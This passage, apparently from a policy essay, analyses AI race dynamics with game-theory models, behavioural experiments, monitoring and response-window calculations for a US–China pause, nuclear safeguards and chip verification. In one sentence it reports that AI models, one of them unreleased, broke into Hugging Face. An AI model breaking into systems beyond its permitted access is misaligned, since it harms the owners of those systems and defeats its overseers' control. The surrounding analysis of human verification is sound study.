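| 0.7 | 0.20 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 101% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 238% |

At a hazard of 0.6, restraint fails if a company can hide its work for longer than it would take to raise its profits by about a fifth. The less the companies fear a catastrophe, the sooner each needs to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through outside evaluators working inside the laboratory.

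The assumption that a model is harmless until release is doubtful, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a company that races in secret takes on the risk before it earns anything from the new capability. This makes a breakout less attractive to the company than the formula implies, but more dangerous to everyone else.

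Fudenberg and Koh model companies, and say only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments have more reason than companies to count the deaths of their citizens as a loss, which favours restraint. They may also care more about their position relative to the rival, which would put β closer to α. With α = 2 and β = 1.8, the first cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the second stays at 1.0. Restraint would then be possible at much lower levels of danger, because two rivals who care mainly about rank lose little by slowing down together. But racing would also remain an equilibrium, so the outcome would depend heavily on what each government expected of the other.

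### When knowing the rival's strength raises the risk

Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness seems to contradict an older result. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model also includes enmity, the degree of hostility between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad to each team as a disaster.

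The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams at an enmity of 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A larger μ means that ability matters more relative to cutting corners on safety.

| μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster, because a reckless rival would overtake a more careful leader. With a lead of 1, the leader can be completely safe and still win. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

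The ranking of the three levels of information by risk can change at lower enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities and 78% if each team knows only its own. The chance is still lowest, at 50%, if no team knows any capability, including its own.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make the outcome partly a matter of luck and study two states instead of several teams. The higher the race's decisiveness, m, the more often the stronger state wins. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98% chance if m is 20. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, states that learn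 they are far apart compete less, and this benefit outweighs the danger of learning that they are close.

Ignorance of a rival's progress can also drive a race. The United States pressed ahead with the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

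These models reach a different conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh's largely because each side chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the other does. It can therefore use information about its rival only to judge how hard to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies keep watching and responding to each other, so each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Armstrong and colleagues' teams also learn how strong their rivals were to begin with, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn whether the rival has sped up. Finally, a team that narrowly loses in Armstrong and colleagues' model gets none of the prize, while a company that falls slightly behind in Fudenberg and Koh's still earns nearly as much as its rival.

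Testing a rival's newest model would show both how close the race is and whether the rival has kept its promise. Publishing the results could intensify a race between near-equals who have no agreement, but it would help sustain restraint under an agreement that specifies how to respond to a violation. The danger of intensifying the race is greatest where one small advance could decide it, and is probably greater between two laboratories that are nearly level than between countries half a year or more apart.

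### Groups that pay to avert a loss

Several of these models allow more than one outcome, so it helps to look at what people do when they face a common danger. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment.

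Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk was 90%, one when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. One who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Most of the failures at 50% and 10% are therefore unsurprising. The failures at 90% are more troubling because every member had a strong interest in reaching the target.

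This suggests that a common danger from AI produces restraint only if the parties think it is large, and that even then they may fail to coordinate. The students knew the exact risk and the exact sum that would remove it, whereas governments and laboratories disagree about the risk, and nobody knows how much restraint would be enough.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects cooperation to avoid a catastrophe. Groups of ten had to contribute enough to avoid crossing a threshold beyond which everyone would suffer a loss. Groups that knew where the threshold was almost always avoided catastrophe, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain.

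An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each unit of effort costs the country making it 1, and that a catastrophe would cost each of ten countries 15. If everyone knows the threshold and the group is one unit short, a country can supply the missing unit at a cost of 1 and avoid a loss of 15. Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 units. One more unit of effort then reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 1.5 to the ten countries together but only 0.15 to the country making the effort, which is less than its cost of 1. Each country would therefore rather free ride, and the group is back in a prisoner's dilemma.

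If the range is narrower than 15 units, the extra unit is worth more than 1 to the country that pays, and self-interest again favours paying. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested a dividing line of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Theory predicted that collective action would succeed only when uncertainty was below the line. The results strongly supported the prediction, and behaviour changed sharply around the line. Research that narrows the uncertainty may therefore have little effect on collective action until the uncertainty falls below the line, at which point the effect may be large.

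Groups are also less likely to do what they say when the threshold is uncertain. In these experiments, the proposals, pledges and payments of groups that knew the threshold were closely related, while groups that didn't know it pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged. Even so, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people cooperate more when faced with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold at all.

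AI is a hard case by this standard. Nobody knows at what capability training would become catastrophic, or whether a sharp threshold exists, and there are no agreed odds. It is unclear how much the lack of agreed odds matters. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that groups in some experiments did better when they knew the probabilities of the possible thresholds, while other experiments found no significant difference.

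The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, always know exactly where the safety threshold is. They can sustain restraint even if the hazard rises gradually from zero, because each responds to the other over time, but they still need to know where to stop. If the experiments are a guide, more alarming estimates of a catastrophe's severity are unlikely to produce much restraint where it is lacking. Better evidence about which capabilities are dangerous would be more useful.

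Negotiators could also replace the unknown threshold with an agreed one, such as a compute cap. This would settle what counts as a violation, but it wouldn't recreate the incentives in the experiments with a known threshold. Slightly exceeding the cap usually wouldn't trigger the catastrophe, so the other parties would have to deter violations themselves.

### An AI race with human players

The students in Milinski and colleagues' experiment gained nothing by getting ahead of one another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied the pressure of competition in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The experiment, which 340 people completed, paired participants online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which advanced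 it by 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth round each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The participant with the most steps won 100 units of experimental money, and tied participants split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

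| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Average share of Unsafe choices from the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but participants did not. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, also did not predict their choices in the race. Participants chose Unsafe more often at 10% than at the higher levels, but the researchers added the 10% treatment later, and its participants came from a different mix of countries.

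The rules of the race help explain why a threat of 90% had so little effect. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. If the other does the same, each earns 59 units. If the other chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and has 110.4 units, with a 10% chance of losing them, for an average of about 99. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead decides the race.

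The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. A participant whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe too. This fits earlier evidence that most people cooperate conditionally, and it suggests that one side's haste can spread to the other. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that it does not establish cause and effect.

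The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. But in the full statistical analysis, this association appears mainly among participants who had chosen Safe in the previous round, and it is barely statistically significant there. Among those who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated association is reversed.

The setback in this experiment also affected only the winner. It therefore tests how people respond to competition when recklessness endangers only themselves, not when it endangers everyone. The climate experiments had a shared loss but no race, so none of them tests the combination of a race and a shared loss at the centre of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

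Role-playing exercises come closer to that combination, but their evidence is much looser. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players represent the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Their evidence is the recollections of the three people who ran the sessions, and it includes no controlled comparisons between different rules. They report that several teams often reached the most powerful form of AI at about the same time, which suggests that a small lead need not be decisive. But the companies in the game tended to stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally, and they usually cooperated only when a government stepped in. Even after agreeing to slow down and concentrate on safety, players found it hard to trust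 one another and often deceived one another.

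## Detecting a breakout in time to respond

The repeated-play calculations assumed that both governments see every move, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can observe each other except during the lag before release. Real evidence is less clear. A jump in a data centre's electricity use could come from a secret training run or from a busy month for customers. A government can therefore miss a rival's breakout, or suspect one when the rival has kept its word.

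### Punishing parties that have not cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that each produce less to keep the price high. No firm can see how much the others produce. They can all see the market price, but it falls both when a firm overproduces and when customers buy less. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger price, all the firms produce as much as they would without a cartel. After a fixed number of periods, they go back to restricting output.

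In this equilibrium nobody cheats. Each firm can work out that its rivals would not profit from cheating, so it knows that a low price came from weak demand. The firms still respond with a price war, because if they let low prices pass out of trust, any of them could overproduce without consequences and the trust would no longer be justified. Price wars therefore recur for as long as the cartel lasts, and Green and Porter reject the view that they must be signs of failed attempts to form one. By the same reasoning, a short return to racing would not prove that an AI agreement had collapsed.

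Gan's payoffs show how expensive this can be. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, both governments always comply, and in 5% of rounds the evidence wrongly points to a breakout. If the punishment is permanent, the value of restraint, V, satisfies

V = 2.5 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 10),

where 10 is the value of racing forever. This gives V = 20.3. Without false alarms restraint would be worth 25, so the errors destroy almost a third of the 15 that cooperation adds to racing. On average the first false alarm comes in the twentieth round. If a round is a month, an agreement that both sides kept faithfully would last less than two years.

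### Shorter punishments and consultation

Limiting how long the punishment lasts recovers most of the loss. The table applies the same formula to an agreement in which both sides race for a set number of rounds after an alarm and then return to restraint. For this threat to deter a one-round breakout, the breakout must set off the alarm with at least the probability in the last column.

| Length of racing after an alarm | Value of restraint | Detection rate needed |
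|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 24.4 | 59% |
| 2 rounds | 23.8 | 35% |
| 5 rounds | 22.7 | 20% |
| Permanent | 20.3 | 13% |

Better detection therefore allows a milder punishment, so errors do less harm. These figures assume that no party can win the contest permanently by breaking out for a single round.

Consultation reduces the number of false alarms that lead to punishment. If the parties met before responding and cleared up four out of five false alarms, the error rate would fall from 5% to 1%, and restraint would be worth 23.8 even with a permanent punishment. If the punishment were two rounds of racing instead, restraint would be worth 24.7. The benefit depends on guilty parties being unable to use the consultation to avoid punishment.

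Cartel members also can't tell from the price who overproduced, so they have to punish everyone. Evidence about AI might at least point to a country. The violator could then do the penance described earlier, holding back while its rival races, but a falsely accused government would have little reason to accept it. States could also agree to looser limits. Green and Porter note that cartel members do best to restrict output somewhat less than a monopolist would, because a smaller temptation to cheat calls for fewer and shorter price wars. An AI agreement that allowed slow, declared progress might benefit in the same way.

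Reviewing the evidence more often does not always help. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) prove that the strength of players' incentives has a limit, which depends on the players' patience, the precision of monitoring and how much payoffs vary while they cooperate. More frequent reviews make each round shorter, so each party cares almost as much about the next round as about the present one, but has less evidence to judge by.

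### How people respond to unreliable evidence

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested how people cope with such errors. They had 206 participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round. One group saw exactly what their partners had done. In a second group, each choice produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time, and both partners saw both signals. In a third, participants saw only the signal of their partner's choice. The figures below come from the working-paper version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015). The first two columns of percentages cover the last four games of each session.

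| Monitoring | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation after cooperating and seeing one bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 65% | 46% | 41% |
| Noisy, seen by both | 73% | 58% | 55% |
| Noisy, private | 61% | 46% | 47% |

Cooperation survived the noise largely because participants adjusted to it. They were more willing to let a single bad signal pass, and many waited for two or three before retaliating. Had they all used a permanent trigger under shared noisy monitoring, they would have kept only 37% of the gain from full cooperation. Noise can still be harmful. Although participants cooperated more overall with shared noisy signals than with exact ones, a statistically significant difference, an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette found that cooperation fell steadily as noise increased.

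The result for private signals is more surprising, because in theory private monitoring makes cooperation much harder. Suppose a player who expects the partner to cooperate sees a bad signal. The signal is probably an error, and the partner doesn't know the player saw it. Retaliating would probably send the partner a bad signal and start a fight, so the player prefers to do nothing. But if both players always reason this way, neither will be punished for cheating. Governments that rely on their own intelligence services are in this position. An inspectorate that reports to both governments would turn private signals into shared ones. Real cartels have valued shared signals. Aoyagi and colleagues cite evidence that producers of citric acid, lysine and vitamins went to great lengths to make sales figures known within their cartels.

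In the experiment, a participant who overlooked a real defection lost one round's payoff and could respond in the next. A government that waited for a second or third bad signal could lose much more if its rival used the time to pull ahead.

### The response window

The response window is the time from the start of a breakout until a response can no longer restore the other party's position. Gan calculates it for a leader and a follower who pause when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused, it advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Copying closes about a tenth of the gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

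In a simpler version where research speed is constant, catching up takes ln(1 + u)/k months, where k is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the initial ratio of copying to the follower's own research. With k = 13.2% and u = 3.9, a six-month lead lasts 12 months. If the follower copied nothing, the lead would last six months.

Gan takes both the six months and the 12 from a scenario, not from measurements, and uses them to work out how much the follower must be copying. The scenario is by the AI Futures Project, a research group that also proposes a five-year pause between the United States and China.

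Gan calculates the window by subtracting the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the main example the restart is immediate, so the leader has the full 12 months to answer a breakout by the follower. Gan assumes that the follower also has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader.

### How much monitoring deters, and who will pay for it

Gan then asks whether both governments would accept an agreement with paid monitoring. Monitoring produces an average of m findings per month while a country is cheating, and the response window is w months. A violator escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). If it escapes, it gets the breakout payoff, T = 3.2. If it is detected, the rival restarts, both race, and each gets R = 1.0. The rival is better off restarting because it would get only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

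Compliance pays C = 2.5, so a government complies if

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w = ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

With a window of 12 months, the monitors need to produce 0.032 findings a month to deter a breakout. At that rate, they would catch one within the window only 32% of the time, which is enough because a violator loses more than twice as much if caught as it gains if it escapes.

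Gan also subtracts 27m from each country's payoff for monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than mutual racing, so the agreement is worthwhile only if m is at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The lowest m that deters a breakout equals this limit when w = 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout reduces each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds. If it is longer, an agreement can last, although mutual racing remains an equilibrium too.

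Monitoring at the threshold for deterrence would still let 68% of attempted breakouts succeed, so a government may want much more. Holding the chance of success to 10% would require 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the countries would pay for. Even if they spent the whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. By the same formula, the price of monitoring would have to fall by about 70% for them to afford a 10% limit. The agreement therefore depends on each government calculating as it does in the model. A government that overestimated its chances of going unnoticed might well cheat, and would probably succeed.

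### Why time runs out during a pause

A pause in capability research does not stop the construction of data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but twice the research capacity.

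| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Findings per month needed | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Voluntary restraint can hold only until month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. The capability gap stays the same throughout, so tracking it alone would not reveal this change.

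How long restraint can last depends heavily on the price of monitoring and the growth of compute. At half the price, it can last to month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. At twice the price, there is no agreement. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, restraint could last to month 10.9.

A slow response also shortens the time that restraint can last. If each country needs a month to restart its programme, restraint can hold only to month 14.8, and if each needs two months, only to month 10.9. Consultation can prevent a false alarm from ending the agreement early, but it adds to the response time and so makes the agreement unsustainable sooner. It therefore needs a strict time limit. Gan omits this trade-off by assuming that every finding is true.

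The window also limits the length of the short stages suggested earlier, since each must end before the follower could catch up. On these figures, the first stage could last up to 12 months, but a stage that began at month 24 would have to be shorter than 5.7 months.

The danger may be less acute because the simulation does not support Gan's view that the follower's overtaking of the paused leader would be decisive. Even if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, at month 39.6. A breakout by the follower is therefore a serious threat only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it against the leader before the race was over.

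### Rivals of similar strength

The 12-month window also requires the follower to do little research of its own. In Gan's calibration, the follower does only as much research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, and 81% of its initial progress comes from copying. The next table keeps the six-month lag but gives the follower more research capacity, measured as a share of the leader's compute.

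| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Initial progress from copying | Time to catch up at the start, in months | Last month in which restraint can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 | Never |

Recent estimates put the best Chinese models about as far behind the American ones as the follower in this table. If China's laboratories owe most of their progress to American methods, the window is long, and better security against theft would make it longer. Halving the rate of copying adds almost three months to the initial 12. But if they would progress at about the same speed without an American model to learn from, the agreement might fail within months.

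Cheaper monitoring matters most in such cases. Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, so an agreement with this follower could begin, but by Gan's formulas it would last only about five months.

When two countries have equal compute and capability, a breakout puts the violator ahead at once. Whether the other country can still respond depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is enough, restraint can never hold. If it takes 12 months' worth, restraint can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

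The leading American laboratories are closer to one another than the two countries are, so these last results may describe them better than the main example does. If so, laboratories would need faster and cheaper detection than governments would, unless they could rely on their own government to stop a violator.

Unequal prospects also shorten the agreement. If the leader would win 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from a breakout, and the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9.

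### Matched safety research

The parties can also make the agreement last longer by making restraint more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement commits the follower to match the leader's rate, the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls from 2.3% to 1.6%.

To estimate the effect on the agreement, Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk assumed in the payoff table. This lowers the risk to 6.8% and raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and restraint can hold until month 25.5. The extra months come from applying a percentage from one set of invented numbers to another, so at best they indicate the size of the effect.

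Somebody also has to check that the safety research is taking place. The gain disappears if these checks raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. The extra cost could be small if the inspectors who verify the pause can check the safety programme on the same visits.

### When the threat to restart is not credible

In the payoff table, the risk of catastrophe is 10% under mutual restraint and 40% in a race. The simulation that produces the response window uses much more extreme risks, 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause and 80% for a race from the start. With those risks, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather let the follower advance than join a race likely to kill everyone. The follower knows this, so monitoring can't deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to race becomes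 credible. By month 10.4 the response window is too short, so the agreement can hold by itself for only about four months.

Lower danger does not make the agreement last. When Gan sets the risk of full-speed development at 25% instead of 75%, the threat to restart development is credible from the first day, but restraint prevents less harm, so the countries will spend less to protect it. The agreement then fails almost immediately, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

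None of these dates is a forecast. The price of monitoring and the payoffs are both illustrative, and Gan's game covers a single decision at each review date, which leaves out the extra reason to comply that repeated dealings provide. The more robust result is that the time to respond shrinks as long as compute grows.

### Timeliness in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a similar idea for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections meant to prevent the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) explains in its *Safeguards Glossary*. Inspectors have to discover a diversion before the state can use the material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule that the time to detection should roughly equal the conversion time, which is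 how long a state would need to turn the diverted material into parts of a nuclear explosive.

Under the rule, planners make the pessimistic assumption that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the processes and has built the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The agency may accept a longer detection time if it has concluded that the state has no undeclared material or activities. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could likewise assume the worst about a country with unknown data centres and allow slower checks where they had accounted for all the chips.

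FDD (2017), an American think tank, describes an inspection goal with two components, one for the quantity of material that inspectors must account for and one for timeliness. A failure to meet either is not in itself evidence of diversion. A similar distinction between a gap in the evidence and an accusation would protect an AI agreement from some of the false alarms that make punishment so damaging.

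Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported wide disagreement among nuclear specialists over how to define timeliness and how much of it inspectors needed. Many member states had come to care more about assurance that nobody was diverting material than about deterrence through the risk of early detection. According to FDD, the agency in practice gives more weight to the quantity component than to timeliness.

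Timely detection would be harder to treat as secondary in AI, because the equivalent of the conversion time, which is how long a follower needs to catch up after breaking out, keeps falling during a pause. Gan's example is a standard that requires detection within a year, which suits the first day of the pause. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower caught up more than a month earlier. The time allowed would have to fall from under 12 months at the start to under 5.7 months by month 24, and would have to cover any consultation and the time needed to restart.

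## Checking compliance in AI training

Gan calculates how often monitors must find evidence of a violation, but does not specify what evidence they would look for. That is part of verification, the process of declaring what a party does, monitoring it and deciding whether it complies. Most verification proposals for AI focus on chips. Anyone with access can copy data or an algorithm in minutes, but training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a large cluster fills a building and uses a lot of electricity.

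### Two proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would halt advances in AI capability, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. The treaty measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. It also restricts research that would make AI more capable or make the treaty harder to verify.

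The draft treaty's limit on training is low compared with the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Scher and colleagues prefer caution because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which ban large training runs, with thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft treaty also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which matters if post-training now takes most of the compute, as SemiAnalysis estimates.

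Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move into a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴.

The other proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. It would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, from 2030 to 2040. Until then, AI would keep advancing under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes three steps: the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips, and move nearly all of those into data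 centres that each side can audit.

Under the rules described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Sites that train models would have to enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, either government would be able to halt the chips.

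The two proposals need similar inspections, but Plan A can tolerate more error. Under a complete halt, a small secret project keeps advancing while everyone else stands still. Under Plan A, the declared projects advance too, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the Plan A team thinks a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with them, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. Neither plan is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist, and Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own team gives it only a 3–15% chance of happening.

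Koopmanschap and Barten divide the technical work into three tasks: keeping new chips from reaching uncontrolled sites, finding existing chips outside control, and making sure that controlled chips are not used to break the rules. The eight proposals focus mostly on chips already under control. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first.

### Tracking new chips

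Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures about 90% of them, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten add that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that the factories need, and that only three firms make the high-speed memory. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and check that it arrived at a monitored data centre. If fewer chips arrived than left the factory, inspectors would know roughly how many were missing.

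Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to work with today's industry. In the worst case, governments could stop all production, because there are so few plants. Chips could still disappear in transit, and small losses would matter more if a violation needed fewer chips. A secret factory for frontier chips is not a realistic threat for now, because the plants are too large and complex to hide. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

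Parts of the system already exist. Astral Codex Ten reports that in January 2026 the US administration began to require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security and to have an outside laboratory confirm each chip's performance. These rules apply only to a scheme for selling certain chips to China, and they serve only one government. Under Plan A, auditors from both countries would take part, so Americans would inspect Chinese factories and vice versa. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

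Inspectors also have to make sure that chips stay where their owners declared them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-tech method, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in. The high-tech alternative is to use chips that report their own location remotely.

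### Finding chips that nobody declared

Tracking new production does not cover the chips that companies have already sold. Most of these are in large data centres whose owners would declare them when the agreement began. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on the draft treaty from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that governments could locate the large sites within days or weeks, using sales records, reporting duties and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Moving the chips into monitored facilities would take longer.

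Compliance is hard to check when some chips can't be traced. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, and has found the buildings that house 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so governments could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

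Plan A gives a more optimistic estimate, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. But 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips, and Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000. The missed chips could therefore be enough for a frontier training run, if one party held them and could use them together. Plan A calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan depends heavily on this estimate, because it allows the plan to work despite an incomplete search.

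Satellite images are the main tool a government can use without the other side's permission. They work well for large sites, whose cooling equipment is unusual for a building of their size. They work less well for smaller sites, which need only the kind of cooling that hospitals, hotels and offices have. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who take the number of data centres from estimates published in 2023.

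| Size of facility, in H100s | Power it draws | Data centres in the world at least this large | Does it stand out in satellite images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | No |

The 10 MW threshold is based on a single piece of open research. A computer program identified every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones, but the program was tested only on sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

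Satellite images can also help check what owners declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared pictures of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with what the companies had announced, and found inconsistencies. Electricity records can add evidence, because a data centre draws a large, steady load, but so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines. A foreign inspector would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

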